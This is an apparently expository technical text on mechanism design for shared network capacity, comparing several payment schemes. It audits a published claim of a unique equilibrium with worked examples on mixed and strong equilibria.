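Sinha and Anastasopoulos assume that every constraint affects at least two users, because someone else has to set each user's price. They also assume that everyone receives something at the optimum, that all users know the constraints, and that, for private goods, using more never loosens a constraint.

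### The three users

With a capacity of 12, the three users can reach the optimum by demanding 6, 4 and 2 units and each quoting a price of 4. They pay 24, 16 and 8, which leaves them with utilities of 18, 8 and 2.

User 1 can no longer gain by manipulating the price. If it quotes a price of 3, it still pays 4 per unit and incurs a penalty of 1, while the others' price falls to 3.5. If it demands 7 units, the planner scales this down to about 6.46, and user 1's utility falls to about 17.9. If it demands 5 units, its utility is at most 17.5.

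The game has other equilibria, but they all have the same allocation. For example, the users could demand 12, 8 and 4 units, or 60, 40 and 20, and still receive 6, 4 and 2.

With a capacity of 30, the users demand 10, 8 and 6 units, quote a price of zero and pay nothing. A positive price cannot hold in equilibrium because some capacity would be idle. The same rules therefore handle both binding and slack constraints, which Kelly's rule can do only with an extra request from each user.

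### Returning the revenue

The planner collects 48 from the three users. If it has no use for the money, it can return it without changing anyone's incentives, as long as each user's refund depends only on the other users' messages, so that no user can affect their own refund.

When all n users on a link quote the same price p, Sinha and Anastasopoulos's refund for user i is p/(n − 1) times the sum of the other users' demands. In the example:

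| User | Tax | Refund | Net payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | −12 | 22 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 0 | 76 |

The refund depends on what users demand, while the tax depends on what they receive. If all three users raise their demands in the same proportion, their allocations and taxes stay the same but their refunds grow. For example, if they demand 60, 40 and 20 units, they still receive 6, 4 and 2 and pay 48 in total, but the refunds come to 480, so the planner loses 432. A user who inflates its demand alone ends up worse off, because it receives more than it wants at that price. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove budget balance only for equilibria in which the demands fit within the constraints, but the inflated demands, which exceed the constraints, are also an equilibrium.

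A simpler refund avoids this problem for capacity constraints. Suppose the planner pays cp̄₋ᵢ/n to each of the n users on a link, an amount that depends only on the others' quotes. In every equilibrium, either the price is zero or the link is full, so revenue is c times the common price, and the refunds add up to the same amount. In the example, each user would get back 16, and the net payments would be 8, 0 and −8.

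Balancing the budget outside equilibrium is harder, because the planner must also return the penalties. Sinha and Anastasopoulos do this when every constraint affects at least five users and the demands fit within the constraints. The third tax term contains products of two users' prices and two other users' demands. The planner needs a fifth user to receive that money, so that none of these four can influence their own refund.

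### What unlimited demands contribute

The stationarity step assumes that a user who wants more can always ask for more. This holds in Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism because demands have no upper limit. A real system would probably have a limit, if only because a form field or data packet can hold only so many digits.

Suppose no user may demand more than 1,000 units. All three users demand 1,000 and quote a price of zero. The planner scales the demands down to (4, 4, 4), and nobody pays anything. This is an equilibrium:

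- Each user would like more than 4 units, but none can raise its demand.
- Asking for less would only reduce a user's share.
- Quoting a positive price would incur a penalty and would not change the user's own allocation or price.

The values are 32, 24 and 16, for a total of 72 instead of 76. Raising the cap does not help, because the same equilibrium exists with a cap of a million.

There are other bad equilibria. Suppose everyone quotes a price of 3, users 1 and 2 demand the cap, and user 3 demands two thirds of it. The allocation is then (4.5, 4.5, 3), with a total value of 74.25. User 3's marginal value equals the price, while the other two would like more but cannot ask for it. There is an equilibrium at every common price between 0 and 4, and only the one at 4 is optimal.

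Without the cap, these equilibria disappear because a larger demand at a price of zero always brings a larger share. Users who want more keep outbidding each other, and no user has a best reply. The integer game in Maskin's theorem removes bad equilibria in the same way, so the objection to "tail-chasing" applies here too. The mechanism's messages look much more natural than a list of everyone's preferences and a whole number, but part of the proof still depends on users being able to outbid each other without limit.

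A designer who has to cap demands can change the penalties instead. Let Y be total demand and κ a positive constant, and replace the second and third tax terms with

(pᵢ − max(0, p̄₋ᵢ + κ(Y − c)))².

Each user now does best to quote more than the others' average when demand exceeds capacity, and less when there is spare capacity. But the users cannot all quote more than the average of the others, so total demand cannot exceed capacity in equilibrium. They cannot all quote less either, so spare capacity is possible only if every quote is zero. If the link is exactly full, all quotes are equal. As long as the cap is above the amount any user would want for free, stationarity then follows as before, and every equilibrium is optimal. Sinha and Anastasopoulos's refunds would also balance in every equilibrium, because total demand never exceeds capacity there.

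### Local public goods

Users who share limited capacity affect each other through the capacity they take up, but in other networks users affect each other directly. For example, a transmission to one phone interferes with some nearby phones, and a town's pollution control benefits its neighbours. Sharma and Teneketzis call these actions local public goods because each affects only part of the network.

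In their mechanism, every user proposes a level and a price for each action that affects it, including its own. The planner sets the action to the average of the proposed levels. To set the payments, it arranges the users whom the action affects in a circle. If user i comes before user h, and h before k, user i pays

(πₕ − πₖ)z + πᵢ(bᵢ − bₕ)² − πₕ(bₕ − bₖ)²,

where z is the level of the action, the b's are the proposed levels and the π's are the proposed prices. The first term is a personal price like Walker's. The second is a penalty for disagreeing with the next user, and the third passes on the next user's penalty as a subsidy. Around the circle, all the payments cancel, so the budget balances for any messages.

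Each action must affect at least three users. With only two, user k would be user i, who could then lower the price by proposing a higher π.

The penalties vanish in equilibrium because a user who disagrees with the next user does best to propose a price of zero. Each user can move every action that affects it to any level by changing its own proposals. So at its personal prices, no user would prefer any other list of levels to the equilibrium one. Adding up these comparisons over all users cancels the prices, so the equilibrium levels maximize total value.

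This proof uses neither derivatives nor multipliers, so it still holds for functions with kinks. In the earlier example, two players who each received min(x, y) but controlled only one of the numbers could get stuck at (0, 0), because neither could raise both. Here, every user can propose changes to all the actions that affect it. The proof that an equilibrium exists still requires concavity.

Sharma and Teneketzis point out that Hurwicz's mechanism is the special case of theirs in which every action affects everyone. Their version uses fewer messages when each action affects only a few users. It also lets each user's range of possible actions stay private, whereas Sinha and Anastasopoulos's planner has to know the constraints. With private ranges, however, the planner may prescribe an impossible action if the users have not reached an equilibrium.

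The guarantee of voluntary participation means that a town is at least as well off taking part as it would be leaving the network altogether. It does not cover a town that stays out of the agreement but still benefits from the cleaner air, and such a town may well prefer to let the others pay.

### Groups that share a connection

Some problems combine private and public goods. When several people watch the same live video, the network can use multicast, which sends the video over each link once, at the highest quality anyone in the group requested. Groups compete for capacity, while the members of a group share it. Sinha and Anastasopoulos adapt their approach to this case in *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks* (2013).

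For example, suppose users 1 and 2 watch one video and user 3 watches another on a link with a capacity of 9. One more unit for the first video benefits two users, so the planner adds their marginal values together. The optimum gives users 1 and 2 a rate of 7 each and leaves 2 units for user 3. At these rates, the marginal values are 3, 1 and 4, so user 3 should pay 4 per unit, while users 1 and 2 should split the same price, paying 3 and 1. Users 1 and 2 would each like the other to pay more, so the designer has to deal with free-riding within the group as well as competition between groups.

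The mechanism has only optimal equilibria, satisfies voluntary participation, and scales down infeasible demands as before. Users have to send one extra signal for the budget to balance in equilibrium.

### One-number bids with personal prices

The mechanisms above require several numbers from each user. Kelly's rule requires only one, but it can lose up to a quarter of the highest possible total value, and far more if users cannot bid separately on each link.

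Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, show that every equilibrium can be far from optimal if each user submits a single bid for a whole path. Consider a chain of 100 links, each with a capacity of 1 and a local user who values capacity at 1 per unit. A long-distance user needs all 100 links at once and values capacity at 10 per unit. Total value is highest, at 100, when the local users get everything. In every equilibrium, however, the long-distance user gets 10/11 of each link, and total value is about 18.

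To avoid such losses, Yang and Hajek keep the single number but change the payments. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, mechanism charges each user for the value that the others lose because of its presence. Users normally report whole valuation functions, but here user i submits only a number wᵢ, which the planner treats as a report of the valuation wᵢ ln x, or wᵢ times some other concave function. The planner then applies the usual VCG rules to these stand-in valuations.

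Each user's logarithm differs from their true valuation, but it only has to match that valuation's slope at the optimum. With a capacity of 12, the three users bid 24, 16 and 8 and receive 6, 4 and 2. At this allocation, the slopes wᵢ/xᵢ all equal 4, as do the true marginal values.

User 1 pays the loss it causes in the others' stand-in valuations. Without user 1, users 2 and 3 would receive 8 and 4 units instead of 4 and 2, so user 1 pays 16 ln 2 + 8 ln 2, or about 16.6. Users 2 and 3 pay about 13.0 and 7.3.

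These payments come to about 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 per unit, so the largest user pays the least per unit. These averages are all below 4, but a small additional amount would cost each user exactly 4 per unit, so no user wants to change their bid. Revenue is about 37. The planner can bring revenue close to 48 or close to zero, without changing the allocation, by choosing a different family of stand-in functions. It can also return part of the money to the users, and *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) presents rebates that do this.

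An efficient equilibrium always exists, but inefficient ones may exist too. Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, describe a "bluff" in which one user bids so high that the others give up. Suppose user 3 bids 120 and users 1 and 2 bid nothing. User 3 gets the whole link for free, because it displaces nobody. If user 1 entered, it would have to pay at least 10 per unit, which is all its first unit is worth. User 2 has even less reason to enter. If user 3 can leave unwanted capacity idle, total value is 18 instead of 76. The second-price auction had a similar inefficient equilibrium, with bids of 0 and 20.

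Johari and Tsitsiklis also give conditions that exclude bad equilibria. On a single full link, every equilibrium in which at least two users receive something is efficient. That leaves only the cases where one user takes everything, which are easy to rule out if at least two users have unlimited marginal value at zero, since they will always want some capacity. In a network, Yang and Hajek require every link to have two such users who use no other link. The three users do not satisfy this condition, because their first units are worth only 10, 8 and 6.

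A designer can also add a virtual bidder that always makes a small bid. User 3 would then compete with the virtual bidder for capacity, so its best bid would depend on how much it values extra capacity, and it could no longer bluff without lowering its own payoff. The virtual bidder takes some capacity, but the equilibria become efficient as its bid approaches zero.

### Pollution and other shared costs

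Sometimes the resource has no fixed limit, but using more of it imposes a rising cost. John Duggan and Joanne Roberts studied this case in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (2002). In their model, the regulator knows how much damage pollution does but not how much it costs each firm to pollute less. Each firm chooses its own pollution and reports that of a neighbouring firm. The regulator sets each firm's price at the marginal damage of total pollution, calculating that total with the neighbour's report of the firm's pollution in place of the firm's own choice. Firms also pay a penalty for inaccurate reports.

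The same idea fixes the problem in an earlier example. Carrying X units on the shared link cost X²/6, and the planner charged the marginal cost, X/3. The users bought too little because each knew that buying less would lower the price. Suppose the planner instead computes user 1's price from the amounts that users 2 and 3 choose and from user 2's report of the amount user 1 will take, so that user 1 can no longer change its own price. User 2 wants to avoid the penalty, so its report is correct in equilibrium and the price is still X/3. The only equilibrium allocation is (6, 4, 2), at a price of 4, and net value rises from about 50.8 to 52.

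This mechanism works with two players, but each has to predict a neighbour's choice. The budget need not balance. In the example, the users pay 48, but the traffic costs 24 to carry.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What each player sends | Are all equilibria optimal? | Budget | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | one number | yes | always balances | at least three people |
| Sinha and Anastasopoulos | a demand, and a price for each constraint | yes, if demands have no cap | balances with refunds when demands fit | at least two users on each constraint |
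| Sharma and Teneketzis | a level and a price for each action that affects it | yes | always balances | each action affects at least three users |
| Yang and Hajek | one number | only with enough competition | usually a surplus | two users on each link who always want some |
| Duggan and Roberts | its own choice and a report on a neighbour | yes | may not balance | the planner knows the shared cost |

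For a hard capacity limit, the designer mainly chooses between Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism and the one-number bids. The first guarantees the optimum even when a single user might otherwise take over the link, but the designer must handle capped demands and inflated refunds. If several users will clearly always want some capacity, the one-number bids are easier to explain and have no bad equilibria. All these guarantees assume that players choose their messages separately. Users who agree in advance on what to quote can lower each other's prices.

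A planner who cannot charge money can use Plaut's token bids. For each user, the sum of b^(1 − ρ) over all links can be at most 1, where b is the user's bid on a link and ρ reflects how much the planner cares about total bandwidth rather than equality. Plaut leaves open the case where ρ is 1, meaning only the sum of bandwidths matters. The exponent is then zero, so positive bids of any size count the same towards the limit, and users no longer have to choose where to bid more.

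## Auditing a claim that the equilibrium is unique

Garjani and colleagues argue for strong implementation from two premises, that the optimum is an equilibrium and that the game has no other equilibrium. The argument is valid, but the conditions they impose to guarantee these premises contradict each other. Their payment formula does make every equilibrium optimal, though for a different reason. The game can still have many equilibria, and a user can end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

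### The payment formula and the argument for it

Each user i requests a quantity xᵢ and quotes a price pᵢ for each resource, and the planner grants the requests. Garjani and colleagues start from a quadratic template for the payments, in which every term is a coefficient times a product of two prices, a price times a quantity, or a single price. They then look for coefficients that give the mechanism the properties they want. Each property becomes a set of conditions on matrices of coefficients:

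- P1 is meant to guarantee exactly one equilibrium.
- P2 makes the planner's optimum satisfy the users' KKT conditions.
- P3 balances the budget in equilibrium.
- P4 is meant to guarantee voluntary participation.

This method lets a designer search for a payment rule systematically, but the conditions are useful only if some coefficients satisfy all of them.

Garjani and colleagues offer a formula, numbered (24) in their paper, that they believe does. For n users and one resource with capacity c, let X be the total of the requests and p̄₋ᵢ the average price that the other users quote. User i pays

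tᵢ = α[½pᵢ² − pᵢp̄₋ᵢ − pᵢ(X − c)/(n − 1) + p̄₋ᵢ(nxᵢ − c)/(n − 1) + Rᵢ],

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale of the payments and

Rᵢ = Σⱼpⱼ²/(2(n − 1)) − Σⱼpⱼxⱼ/(n − 1)² + p̄₋ᵢc/(n(n − 1)).

The sums in Rᵢ run over the users other than i, so user i cannot affect Rᵢ.

The first two terms penalise a quote that differs from the others' average. The third lowers the payment of a user who quotes a high price when requests exceed capacity, and raises it when capacity is idle. Garjani and colleagues describe this term as a fine for exceeding capacity, but its sign makes it a discount. The mechanism needs this discount because users must have a reason to quote higher prices when demand is too high. The fourth term bills user i mainly at the others' price.

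### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

For P1, Garjani and colleagues rely on Rosen's condition, called diagonal strict concavity. It compares any two different message profiles, m and m′. Let gᵢ(m) be the rate at which player i's utility changes with i's own message. As Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, state it, the condition requires positive weights r₁, …, rₙ for which

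Σᵢ rᵢ(mᵢ′ − mᵢ)(gᵢ(m′) − gᵢ(m)) < 0

whenever m and m′ differ. If a message contains several numbers, each contributes its own product to the sum.

To see why this rules out a second equilibrium, suppose m and m′ are two different equilibria and no player's options depend on the others' choices. At m, player i cannot gain by moving towards mᵢ′, so (mᵢ′ − mᵢ)gᵢ(m) ≤ 0. At m′, player i cannot gain by moving back, so (mᵢ′ − mᵢ)gᵢ(m′) ≥ 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the second shows that every term in the sum is at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

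Rosen's condition is stronger than requiring each player to have a single best reply. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, and both receive −(x − y)². Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice, and each player's only best reply is to match the other, but every pair with x = y is an equilibrium. The condition fails because if both players raise their numbers by the same amount, neither player's marginal payoff changes, so the sum is zero.

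This is easy to miss because the terminology varies. According to the abstract of Rosen's paper, every "strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) treats strict concavity and diagonal strict concavity as separate properties and credits Rosen with proving uniqueness for the second.

Analysts often check Rosen's condition with a matrix. They differentiate each player's weighted marginal utility with respect to every message, arrange the derivatives in a matrix G, and add G to its transpose. If the result is negative definite everywhere, meaning that its quadratic form is negative in every direction, then the condition holds. A direction in which the form is zero would make this test fail, so an auditor can start by looking for one. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) rightly proves that Rosen's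 sum is strictly negative for every two different profiles, with all weights equal to 1, before concluding that the equilibrium is unique.

### Why the two sets of conditions conflict

In Garjani and colleagues' game, the direction to try is an equal increase in every user's quoted price, with all requests unchanged. In the template, the rate at which user i's payment changes with its own price is

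Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₙpₙ + (terms without prices),

where the A's are coefficients that the designer chooses. The first part of P2, labelled P2(i), makes them cancel when all prices are equal:

Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢₙ = 0 for every user i.

The second part of P1, P1(ii), requires the quadratic form to be strictly negative. For price changes z₁, …, zₙ that are not all zero, this means

−Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ < 0.

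When every zᵢ equals 1, the left-hand side is minus the sum of all the coefficients, which is zero by P2(i). So no choice of coefficients satisfies both conditions. Weighting the users differently does not help, because each user's coefficients sum to zero.

With three users, the coefficients in user 1's price slope in the payment formula are α, −α/2 and −α/2. They satisfy P2(i) and therefore violate P1(ii). Substituting the formula into the conditions thus shows that it does not satisfy all of them, although Garjani and colleagues say the substitution proves that it does.

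A designer cannot fix this by dropping P2(i), because the common price must be able to match the planner's multiplier. Suppose the three users share a capacity of 12, and each user's marginal value rises by 1 at every quantity. The optimal allocation is still (6, 4, 2), but the multiplier rises from 4 to 5. If α is 1, every user should quote 4 before the change and 5 after it. The condition for a user's best quote does not include the user's valuation, and the requests are the same in both cases, so the condition must hold at both prices. This is possible only if the coefficients sum to zero.

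This flat direction appears whenever an analyst treats multipliers as variables alongside quantities. In *Linear convergence in time-varying generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (2023), the KKT conditions combine players' quantities x with multipliers λ. Under the ordinary way of measuring changes, the terms involving the multipliers cancel, so a change in λ alone contributes nothing. The paper instead uses a measure that mixes changes in quantities with changes in multipliers, and under its assumptions the KKT conditions then have a unique solution.

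A game can fail the matrix test and still have only one equilibrium. Altman and colleagues give an example that uses Kelly's bidding rule, with two users who value every unit equally. This game has exactly one equilibrium, but they prove that it fails the test for every choice of weights, because the matrix is not negative definite when one user bids nothing. They propose a looser condition that lets the analyst rescale the messages before comparing them, for instance by using each user's share of the total bids.

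When α is 1, the original three-user example also has just one equilibrium under the payment formula, in which the users request 6, 4 and 2 and all quote a price of 4. Rosen's condition cannot establish this, because the users' quantity conditions determine the price, and his sum omits their effect when only prices change.

Healy and Mathevet find a related conflict in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*. If each player sends only one number, a mechanism that implements Lindahl or Walrasian allocations in Nash equilibrium cannot also satisfy the contraction property they use to ensure that players' adjustments settle down. They resolve it by letting players send more numbers.

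### A direct proof for the payment formula

P1 and P2 cannot both hold, so strong implementation needs a different proof. Sinha and Anastasopoulos's approach works whether there is one equilibrium or several, and it also suits Garjani and colleagues' formula.

Start with the quotes. For given requests, the payment is strictly convex in the user's own price, so user i has one best quote:

pᵢ = max(0, p̄₋ᵢ + (X − c)/(n − 1)).

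The modified penalty for capped demands uses this target with κ equal to 1/(n − 1), so the same reasoning applies, and the users cannot all quote above the average of the others' quotes or all quote below it.

In every equilibrium, then, the requests fit within capacity, all users quote the same price p, and p is zero if any capacity is idle. These are all the planner's conditions except stationarity.

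For the requests, suppose user i keeps its quote at p. One more unit then raises its payment by

α(np̄₋ᵢ − pᵢ)/(n − 1) = αp.

User i therefore chooses the amount that maximises its value minus αp per unit, and this amount satisfies the stationarity condition with multiplier αp. A user's private limits, if any, restrict this choice in the same way as they restrict the planner's.

One can also finish without derivatives. Let y be any other feasible allocation, with total Y. Each user likes its own amount at least as much as yᵢ at the price αp. Adding up these comparisons gives

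Σᵢ vᵢ(yᵢ) − Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ αp(Y − X) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because either p is zero or X equals the capacity, which Y cannot exceed. Every equilibrium is therefore optimal, and this half of the proof doesn't require valuations to be smooth or concave. With several resources, the argument about quotes applies to each one separately, and the comparison uses the total of the bills.

### Existence and the scale of payments

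Existence does require concavity, and more than the usual amount. Suppose everyone requests the optimal amount and quotes p = λ/α, where λ is the planner's multiplier and the link is full. If user i changes its request by d and its quote by e, its payment rises by

α[pd + e²/2 − ed/(n − 1)].

A user who asks for d more units does best to raise its quoted price by e = d/(n − 1). Its payment then rises by λd − αd²/(2(n − 1)²), slightly less than the λd it would pay at a fixed price of λ.

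The discount is harmless if the user's marginal value falls quickly enough. If it falls by at least k for each further unit, moving d units away from the optimum at a fixed price costs the user at least kd²/2. So the optimum is an equilibrium if

α ≤ k(n − 1)².

The same limit works when capacity is idle, because the discount is then no larger.

For the three users, k is 1 and n is 3, so α may be at most 4. Suppose the planner sets α to 8 with a capacity of 12. The users should then quote 0.5. If user 1 requests 7 units instead of 6 and quotes 1, its value rises by 3.5 and its payment by 3. The optimum is therefore not an equilibrium, and since every equilibrium must be optimal, the game has no equilibrium.

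Before choosing α, the planner therefore has to know a lower limit on how fast marginal values fall. This requirement is easier to meet with more users, and with 50 users α can be as high as 2,401 times k. The requirement also matches the part of P1 that makes each user's utility jointly concave in its own request and quote, so a designer should keep that part and drop only the condition that the form be strictly negative across all users.

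Garjani and colleagues put an upper limit on the quotes and note that the planner can set it high enough not to interfere. The limit must be at least λ/α. Suppose α is 1, the capacity is 12 and the limit is 3. The users then all quote 3 and request 7, 5 and 3 units, a total of 15. Each would like to quote more but cannot, so this is an equilibrium even though the allocation exceeds the capacity. A limit of 10 would be safe, since no user values even its first unit at more than 10.

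### One allocation, many equilibria

The direct proof also shows that when valuations are strictly concave, every equilibrium has the same allocation, and the common quote times α is a valid multiplier for the planner. If α is below the limit above, every valid multiplier also gives an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unique exactly when the planner's multiplier is unique.

Garjani and colleagues' model includes private limits, which can make the multiplier non-unique. This happened when the users' equipment could handle at most 6, 4 and 2 units and the capacity was 12. With α equal to 1, every common price from 0 to 4 is then an equilibrium, because each user wants at least as much as its equipment can handle, so each requests its limit and the requests exactly fill the link.

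The allocation is always (6, 4, 2), with a total value of 76, but the payments differ. When the link is full, the formula reduces to

tᵢ = αp × (n² − n + 1)/(n − 1)² × (xᵢ − c/n),

so a user pays if it receives more than an equal share and is paid if it receives less. With three users, the fraction is 7/4.

| Common price | User 1 pays | User 2 pays | User 3 pays | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
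| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42, 24, 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | −7 | 35, 24, 17 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | −14 | 28, 24, 24 |

This example refutes the uniqueness claim as well as its proof. Strong implementation still holds, because it requires only that the allocation be optimal. But users 1 and 3 prefer different equilibria, and a planner who cares how the money is divided cannot predict the division from the rules.

The example works only because the private limits happen to add up to exactly the capacity. But the multiplier jumps from 0 to just over 4 as capacity falls below 12, so a small loss of capacity could raise user 1's payment from zero to about 14.

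Non-uniqueness is less troublesome when resources duplicate each other. Suppose all three users' traffic must cross two links in a row, each with a capacity of 12, and the users have no private limits. The two links' prices then only have to sum to 4. The users might quote 4 and 0, or 1 and 3, so the game again has infinitely many equilibria, but the payments are the same in all of them because each user's total bill depends only on the sum.

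Similarly, in the mechanism that Sinha and Anastasopoulos designed for groups of users sharing content, the extra signal that balances the budget takes the same value for everyone in each equilibrium, but that value differs between equilibria. The allocation is the same in every equilibrium, and they claim uniqueness only for the allocation. An auditor who reads "the unique Nash equilibrium" should check whether the proof covers the whole message profile or only the allocation.

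### Whether users would take part

Garjani and colleagues' claim of voluntary participation also fails for their formula. Suppose the capacity is 1, α is 1 and the three valuations are 5x − x²/2, 2x − x²/2 and 2x − x²/2. User 1's marginal value is still 4 when it has the whole link, while the others value their first unit at only 2. The optimum gives user 1 everything, and the multiplier is 4. User 1 receives a value of 4.5 and pays

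4 × 7/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 14/3,

or about 4.67. It would be better off staying out.

The proof is meant to show that a user who requests nothing and quotes the equilibrium price never has to pay. One of the P4 conditions therefore requires the coefficients on single prices in each user's payment to sum to at most zero. In the formula, they sum to αc/(n(n − 1)), which is positive. In the example, user 1 would have to pay 2/3 even if it requested nothing.

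The problem arises only when one user receives most of a resource. If no valuation is negative at zero, a user with a concave valuation gets a value of at least λ per unit it receives. Comparing this with the payment shows that nobody loses as long as no user receives more than a share 1 − (n − 1)/n² of any resource. This limit is 7/9 for three users and about 98% for 50. Nobody loses in the original three-user example, since user 1 receives only half the link.

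A designer can remove the problem by changing only the terms that a user cannot affect. Consider the payment

tᵢ = α[p̄₋ᵢ(xᵢ − c/n) + ½(pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)² − (pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)(X − c)/(n − 1)].

Its slopes in user i's own request and quote are the same as before, so the game has the same equilibria. In equilibrium the last two terms vanish, and user i buys its allocation at the price λ and receives an equal share of the revenue. The budget balances, and every user does at least as well as it would by staying out. In the example, user 1 pays 8/3 instead of 14/3 and has a utility of about 1.83, while the other two users receive 4/3 each.

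## Checking mixed strategies and joint deviations

The direct proof for Garjani and colleagues' payment formula assumes that each user sends one definite message and considers changing only that message. Most proofs based on KKT conditions share both restrictions. An auditor therefore still has to check what happens if users choose their messages at random or if several users change their messages together.

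### When players randomise

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to messages instead of picking one. A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises, and each player maximises expected payoff.

A game has no mixed equilibria if every player's payoff is strictly concave in their own message, whatever the others send, and each player's set of possible messages is convex. If the others randomise, a player's expected payoff is a weighted average of strictly concave functions, so it is also strictly concave. A player who tossed a coin between two messages would then do better to send the average of the two. A proof about pure equilibria therefore covers every equilibrium.

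The payoff must be concave in the whole message. Under the payment formula, a user's utility is strictly concave in its request and quote together if α is below k(n − 1)², the same limit that keeps the optimum an equilibrium. For the three users, any α below 4 therefore rules out mixing.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism lacks this property, because it scales demands down when they exceed capacity. Suppose the capacity is 12, everyone quotes a price of 4, and users 2 and 3 demand 4 and 2 units. User 1's utility is 18 if it demands 6 units, 10 if it demands 30 and about 6.5 if it demands 54. A coin toss between 6 and 54 gives an expected utility of about 12.2, more than the 10 from demanding their average of 30. Demanding 6 is still best here, but if the others randomised, two distant demands might tie for best. The earlier proof that every equilibrium is optimal does not cover that case.

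Rounding can also create ties. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025), which studies choices restricted to a grid, notes that a player whose ideal choice lies midway between two grid points may pick either. If payoffs are strictly concave and each message is a single number, a player can mix only between neighbouring grid points, so a fine grid keeps any randomness small.

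Without concavity, the loss can be large. Suppose two radio stations choose frequencies x and y between 0 and 1, and each receives (x − y)², because interference falls as they move apart. The only pure equilibria are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both are optimal. But if each station picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither can gain by deviating. They then choose the same frequency half the time, and each receives 1/2 on average instead of 1.

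*Implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2012) studies what a planner can achieve when mixed equilibria count. In an earlier version, Mezzetti and Renou (2010) argue that a mixed strategy need not mean that a player randomizes, since it can also describe the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. They add that mixed equilibria predict behaviour well in some experiments, including coordination games. Two stations face a similar coordination problem when they have no way to agree on who takes which end of the band.

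### Implementation when mixed equilibria count

Maskin and Sjostrom point out that most of the literature covers only pure equilibria. The general-purpose mechanism in Maskin's theorem can have bad mixed equilibria. A player trying to break a bad equilibrium has to name one outcome without knowing whether the others will agree with one another. If they disagree, the player can get a favourite outcome by naming it along with a high number. If they agree, the planner may refuse that outcome, and the player would have done better to name a more modest one.

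Maskin fixes this by letting players submit a plan as well as an outcome. The plan specifies what the player wants for each outcome and list of valuations the others might agree on. Players no longer have to compromise between the two cases, and monotonicity and no veto power are again sufficient with three or more players.

The repaired mechanism still contains an integer game, so Jackson's 1992 objection to tail-chasing applies. Jackson proposed considering only "bounded" mechanisms, in which every dominated message is dominated by some message that is not itself dominated. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a bounded mechanism that Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava designed for economies. It needs no integer game, but it assumes that players avoid dominated messages. Maskin and Sjostrom also criticise it because a player's only reason to report their own preferences truthfully is that another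 player might send a dominated message.

Mezzetti and Renou go further and allow mixed equilibria to produce the desired outcomes. Their definition requires every optimal outcome to occur with positive probability in some equilibrium, and every outcome that can occur in any equilibrium to be optimal. Their 2010 example has two players, four outcomes and this mechanism:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
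|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | a | b |
| Player 1: bottom | d | c |

In state 1, only a is optimal. Player 1 ranks the outcomes b, a, c, d from best to worst, and player 2 ranks them c, a, b, d. Player 1 prefers top whatever player 2 does, and player 2 replies with left, which gives a. In state 2, all four outcomes are optimal. Player 1 ranks them a, d, c, b, and player 2 ranks them c, d, a, b. The pure equilibria give a and c, and a mixed equilibrium gives all four outcomes with positive probability.

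This goal fails Maskin's monotonicity test because, when state 2 changes to state 1, b rises in both rankings but stops being optimal. Mezzetti and Renou replace the test with set-monotonicity, which applies only when none of the optimal outcomes falls in the rankings. With three or more players, set-monotonicity and no veto power are sufficient for implementation. But if the goal selects a single outcome in each state, the two tests differ mainly in how they treat ties. Counting mixed equilibria then gives the planner little extra freedom and adds equilibria to check.

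*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) considers a still larger class of equilibria, in which players may base their messages on a shared random signal. Every mixed Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so if all of a mechanism's correlated equilibria are optimal, its mixed Nash equilibria are too.

### Strong equilibrium

Even if every pure and mixed Nash equilibrium is optimal, a group might gain by leaving it together. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, rules this out. A message profile m is a strong equilibrium if, for every group C and every list of new messages r_C for its members, at least one member i does not gain:

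uᵢ(m) ≥ uᵢ(r_C, m₋C).

Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because the groups it covers include single players. They also include the group of all players, so the mechanism cannot produce an outcome that is better for everyone than the equilibrium outcome. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines a weaker version, t-strong equilibrium, which covers only groups of up to t players.

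In *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Maskin proves that monotonicity is still necessary for strong implementation. If an outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking, no group acquires a new reason to leave the equilibrium that produced it. But the no-veto-power condition, which helps with Nash implementation, makes strong implementation impossible if there are at least three outcomes and players may rank them in any way.

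The proof uses a cycle of preferences. With three players and three outcomes, suppose the rankings are a, b, c for player 1, c, a, b for player 2 and b, c, a for player 3. If a strong equilibrium produces a, players 2 and 3 both prefer c but cannot get it by changing their messages together. Player 1 must therefore have a message that blocks c whatever the others do. Now suppose players 2 and 3 rank c first and player 1 ranks it last. Under the no veto power condition, c is optimal, so some strong equilibrium must produce it, but player 1 would deviate from that equilibrium to block c. The same argument works if the first equilibrium produces b or c.

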